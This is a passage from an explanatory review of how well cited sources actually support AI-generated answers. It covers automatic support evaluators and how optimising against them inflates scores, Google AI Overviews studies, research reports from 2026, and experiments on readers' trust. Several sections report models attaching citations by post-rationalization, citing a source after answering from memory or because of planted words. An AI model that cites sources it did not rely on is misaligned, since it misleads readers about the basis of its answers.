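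These gains are real, since human raters measured them, but they are smaller than the AutoAIS scores would predict from the trend across the other systems, because searching for the highest score also finds the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose none of the 50 passages supports an answer and the evaluator wrongly accepts 4% of such passages. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one passage is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. The system would cite that passage, and the same evaluator would then count the answer as supported.

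In practice the mistakes are not independent, because a model tends to make the same mistake on similar passages, but the score is still inflated. Bohnet and colleagues therefore reported only human AIS for these two systems and urged other researchers to keep the two uses of an automatic measure separate. The same problem arises when developers train a model to maximize AutoAIS and then report its AutoAIS score.

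### Newer evaluators disagree with one another

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five newer evaluators that do the same job as AutoAIS, but did not test the original T5 model. Two were OpenAI models and three were smaller MiniCheck models trained to check claims against documents. The test data were human-labeled claims from 14 datasets of summaries, answers and other generated text.

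The two best evaluators, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, both had a balanced accuracy of about 77%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that an evaluator accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. But the two often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both evaluators rejected by the number that at least one rejected. If each rejects 100 claims and they have 60 in common, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets. A developer who reads the rejected claims to find out what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions with each evaluator.

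The researchers then compared pairs of systems on the eight datasets that had output from at least six systems. For each pair, they checked whether the human labels and the evaluator's verdicts each showed a statistically significant difference in error rates. On average, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 20%. These figures include pairs where the evaluator found a difference that the human labels did not show, and pairs where it missed one that they did. Neither evaluator ever preferred a significantly worse system.

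They went wrong more often when the systems were closer together. On one set of interview summaries, the human labels showed no significant difference between any of the 15 pairs of systems, but GPT-4 Turbo found a significant difference in one in five. On LFQA, where the systems' error rates ranged from 7% to 79%, it was wrong about only one pair. These errors can occur even when correlations are high. On six of the datasets, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's error rates and the human ones averaged 0.93. The 0.96 correlation for AutoAIS likewise comes from systems with AIS scores between 26.0 and 65.5, so it is little evidence that AutoAIS can reliably compare two systems three points apart.

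The evaluators also relied on shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences appeared in the source. When most of them appeared, the evaluators missed many unsupported claims, including about half of those in summaries and long answers. When few appeared, the evaluators rejected more claims that people had accepted. A system that copies a sentence and changes one number may therefore score better than one that paraphrases correctly.

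This could distort the comparison between retrieve-then-read and post-hoc retrieval, because a model that answers from memory has no source wording to copy. EXPERTQA includes GPT-4 answers of both types, with Google as the search engine. The specialists found 11.7% of claims unsupported when GPT-4 read the sources before answering and 22.1% when the search came afterwards. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classified 16.7% and 74.8% as unsupported, a gap of 58 points rather than 10. The specialists may have been lenient, but probably not enough to explain a difference that large.

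As a remedy, Godbole and Jia proposed calibrating the evaluator on a small set of human labels. A developer takes labeled claims from one system, moves the evaluator's threshold away from 0.5 until it rejects the same share of claims as the raters did, and then uses that threshold for other systems. This reduced the average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims from 14.4 to 3.4 points on answers to search queries and from 15.4 to 6.0 on descriptions of businesses, though individual verdicts can still be wrong. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four datasets they tried.

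### Tests from 2026

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers on four datasets from AttributionBench, including the Attributed Question Answering data. They measured how often a scorer ranks a supported answer above an unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An NLI model was the best scorer on Attributed Question Answering, at 0.90, but scored 0.53 on LFQA. BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts for similarity in meaning, scored 0.69 on Attributed Question Answering and 0.91 on LFQA. When the researchers picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, it scored on average 0.17 below the best scorer for that dataset.

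They also tried Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, as a judge. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on every dataset. Its 0.73 was on the EXPERTQA claims, where none of the eight scorers exceeded 0.62. But it cost about 100 times as much, and 15% of the items had no usable score. On a smaller sample, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with each other far more than with the human labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 between the models and about 0.47 between the models and people. Ding and colleagues take this as a warning that two models can share the same mistakes, though some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels, given the problems that Li and colleagues found in them. The study tested verdicts on single answers, not whether such judges rank whole systems correctly.

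Other checks of language models as judges have had mixed results. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), a Qwen model matched the researchers' judgments of citations 81% of the time on a sample of 200 statements. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with a model on 69% of verdicts about whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. Specialists had found the older NLI model too strict, so automatic scores can be either too low or too high.

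The choice of evaluator can change a result severalfold. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, applied five evaluators to the same cited answers about scientific literature. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the difference came from strict evaluators rejecting good citations. The strictest accepted only 25% of the supported claims in a human-labeled test set. In a comparison of three of the evaluators on 300 sentences, another evaluator accepted 60 to 80% of the citations that any one of them rejected.

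Goo and colleagues also calibrate on human labels, but they set the threshold so that the evaluator catches a chosen share of the unsupported citations, even though this also flags some good ones for review. This worked on new examples of the same kind. But the unsupported examples used for calibration were easy, because each paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the right paper. A threshold that caught 90% of these caught only 37% of a harder set, in which the passage was on topic but did not support the claim. Calibrating again on harder examples restores the catch rate, but people then have to review more citations.

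## 2023 to 2026: What support scores leave unmeasured

Even a perfect evaluator would only establish whether a source supports a statement. The source could still be wrong, or the statement could be irrelevant to the question. The model might also have generated the statement without the source and found the source afterwards.

### Truth and the quality of sources

One of the texts in the RARR experiments contained the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." When Gao and colleagues used the sentence itself as the search query, they found an article repeating that California produces the most. RARR normally turns the text into questions and searches with those instead. Searching for which state produces the most peaches led to a newer article reporting that South Carolina had replaced California as the top producer.

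The first search leads to the better score because RARR has nothing to edit. A system therefore scores higher if its search misses the newer article, even though a reader would want to know about that article whether or not it is right.

The sentence would pass even if a system displayed both articles. RARR counts a statement as attributed if any source supports it, even if another contradicts it. AutoAIS follows the same rule, so if the older article entails the sentence with a probability of 0.95 and the newer one with 0.01, the score is 0.95. Gao and colleagues call this definition permissive and suggest that some applications need a stricter one, which would require a supporting source and no contradicting ones. Under that rule, though, a single unreliable page could disqualify a true statement.

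*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article that the Miami Herald reprinted in 2026, gives an example of a false answer that could be rated as supported. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's system answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the three linked pages was a Wikipedia article that gave both years, so a rater using the permissive rule could find support for the wrong year.

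In another case, the source was a hoax. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, he searched Google for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and the answer ranked him first and mentioned his victory. The claim would meet AIS because "According to the blog post, Germain won" is accurate. Google replied that its protections block most spam and that few people would make such a search.

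Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether statements are true. They treat the source as a reference that users can inspect, and leave its quality to separate measures. They consider checking a statement against a known source necessary but not sufficient for good generated text. Gao and colleagues likewise let the user decide whether a source is trustworthy, and point out that even encyclopedias contain errors and biases. A developer can restrict RARR's search to a collection that the user trusts.

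Measuring support separately from source quality is reasonable, because raters can compare two texts far more easily than they can establish what is true. But neither paper provides a measure of source quality, and without one, a system that cites hoaxes can score as well as one that cites encyclopedias.

### Relevance and the need for a source

A reply can also meet AIS without answering the question. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' test conversations, a user asked when the British Invasion in music happened. The model listed bands at its forefront, including the Beatles and the Kinks. The raters passed the reply because its source contained the same list in almost the same words. The source also gave the answer, the mid-1960s, but the model left it out.

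The raters had followed their instructions. Rashkin and colleagues wanted to measure support separately from other qualities, and they found it hard to train raters to do this because people instinctively judge a reply as a whole. Scoring support separately makes the score easier to interpret, but developers also need to measure whether the system answers the question.

The opposite problem arises with sentences that need no source. RARR's score penalizes "I agree," so a reply with those words and one supported sentence would score 0.5. Gao and colleagues also compare "Frozen is a scary movie," a general claim that many people would dispute, with "I got scared watching Frozen," which describes the speaker's own experience and arguably needs no source other than the speaker.

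Some later measures leave out sentences that don't need a citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They used a language model to identify the sentences that needed a citation and discarded the rest. This is fairer to the system, but whether a sentence needs a citation can be subjective, and a filter that discards too many sentences will make the score too high.

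Citations can also be attached to the wrong part of an answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The response had five citations, all attached to the word "novel" and the title, which was already in the question, and none for the actual answer, "three months." An average over the citations would not reveal the missing citation, because it would include only the five unnecessary ones.

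### Whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues focus instead on whether the model relied on the source it cites. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves a page stating that it is Berlin. The model may take the answer from the page, or it may produce the answer from its training and cite the page because the two match. The answer, citation and support score would be the same in both cases.

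They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits. By their definition of faithfulness, post-hoc attribution is unfaithful by design, because the text exists before the search. RARR is a partial exception, because a source passage shapes the text wherever RARR makes an edit.

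Their experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. For each question from Natural Questions, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then added a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words), to the end of a different document. They ran the model again with the altered document and checked whether it now cited that document for the phrase. Adding a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" to the end of a document does not make it evidence about penguins, so they interpreted such a citation as post-rationalization.

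The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document came from an unrelated question, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. These percentages cover only the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer, which happened 63 to 70% of the time.

The abstract reports that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. That figure is the rate at which the model cited one kind of document after the researchers had tampered with it, not a failure rate for ordinary citations. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and assumed that the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. Confirming that assumption would require examining the model's internal states.

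In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. They planted four words from the model's answer in a passage the model had retrieved but not cited, and left the original source in place. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

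The control measures how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words. For passages the model had not originally cited, this rate is always zero, because removing the words restores the original input and the model is set to give the same output each time. The control matters more for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, it cited these somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, so the rate of 79 to 90% after planting does not show that the words made citation more likely.

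The researchers planted a claim's words in a previously uncited passage, and the table shows how often each model then cited that passage for the claim. The first three datasets use Wikipedia and the fourth uses other web pages.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
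| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results for Qwen2.5-7B as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the datasets, but the rate across all three is closer to one in eight. As in the earlier study, this rate is the share of citations that moved when someone planted words. The rate in normal use could be higher or lower.

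It is also far below 57%. Part of the gap exists because the earlier study excluded cases in which the phrase did not reappear. Counting those as cases where the model ignored the altered document would have lowered the 57% to between 36 and 40%. Differences in the model, prompt or choice of words could explain the rest.

The other three models in the table are search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None was significantly more faithful than the original model, and R-Search was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The study was only large enough to detect changes of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, as they had been trained to do. Still, the result is unsurprising, since the rewards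 do not depend on whether the citations are right.

In both experiments, the planted words are usually a fragment, so the altered passage often does not support the full claim. "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a cartoon summary doesn't establish who played the Joker in a film, and a strict AIS rater would reject the citation. The experiments therefore show that models sometimes attach citations by matching words, but they don't measure how often a model cites a source that supports the claim but played no part in producing it. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading of their results, that the model is following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the words are there. They did not check by hand how often this applies.

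Someone who only wants to check a claim may not care whether the model relied on the cited page. If the page states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it is equally good evidence either way. People also cite sources this way when they look up a reference for something they already know.

Reliance matters more when support is hard to judge. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may have to trust that the model worked from them. Reliance also matters when a source changes. A model that relies on a page should change its answer when someone corrects the page, whereas a model that answers from memory may repeat the old answer and look for another page that agrees. In looking for agreement, it can also miss contrary evidence, as in the peach example.

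### Answers and reports in 2026

Oumi, an AI startup, tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times, using its own measure of support rather than AIS. It searched for 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, a dataset built by OpenAI. Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but support fell. With Gemini 3, 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited, so about 57% of the correct overviews (1 − 39/91) lacked full support. The Miami Herald article puts this share at 56%, up from 37% with Gemini 2.

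Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but it judged support on every claim in the overview, so one unsupported extra detail was enough to fail a correct answer. These figures therefore don't mean that more than half of the correct answers had no source. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported.

An OpenAI model compared the answers with SimpleQA's reference answers, and Oumi's HallOumi++, which the company had not released, judged support. Oumi's staff checked a small sample by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, they report no false positives and about 3% false negatives for the support judge, but a sample this small cannot rule out an error rate of several percent. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells tools for building models like HallOumi and advertises them in its account of the study.

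The choice of text to check probably matters more. Oumi included only overviews whose citations all pointed to specific fragments of web pages, and it compared the claims with those fragments without knowing what text Gemini had received. A claim supported elsewhere on the same page could therefore count as unsupported.

Google said that the study had "serious holes," because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google prefers. The questions are also unusually hard because OpenAI chose ones that at least one model had failed, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Ordinary searches probably produce fewer wrong answers. But errors in the reference answers don't affect the support figures,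 which measure whether a page supports a claim.

Support is also weak in longer texts. In May 2026, researchers at the accounting firm PwC published *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a test of 14 models that searched the web and wrote research reports with citations. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. Support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers call the support check "Fact Check," but it measures agreement with the cited page, which may be wrong.

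Cited pages supported a smaller share of models' claims when the models could search more. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% with a limit of two tool calls (searches and similar actions) to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% with two calls to 58% with 150. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when they have many to combine.

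The scoring may explain part of the decline. Like RARR's, it tests each source separately, so it misses support spread over several pages, and reports based on more searches may contain more sentences that depend on such support. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not the citation was meant to cover them. The researchers used a language model to make the judgments and calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of them.

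A low support score also doesn't show whether a system invented statements or failed to cite them properly, although invention is a much worse failure. Hirsch and colleagues traced mistakes in reports by AI-Q, an open-source Nvidia system in which several models pass information to one another. About 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the model that assembles the report. Roughly 31% of that model's errors were statements with no basis in the material it had received. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material had no citation to begin with.

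### Citations and readers' trust

Unsupported citations would do less harm if readers noticed them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers collected from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some saw reference links with the answers and others did not. The researchers randomly assigned those who saw links to either valid links or invalid ones, such as broken or invented links.

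Links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same for valid and invalid links, and larger among people with less education. The experiment did not test links to working pages that are on topic but don't support the claim, which was the common failure in the PwC test. But readers are unlikely to notice that failure more often than a broken link, because it is harder to spot.

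A smaller experiment suggests that readers are somewhat sensitive to bad citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants ask a chatbot their own questions and rate its answers. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, which were either search results for that answer or random links from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, but less than valid ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

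Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number, but they checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. This weakens the argument that readers can judge the sources for themselves. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but checking may not have caused this, since people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt.
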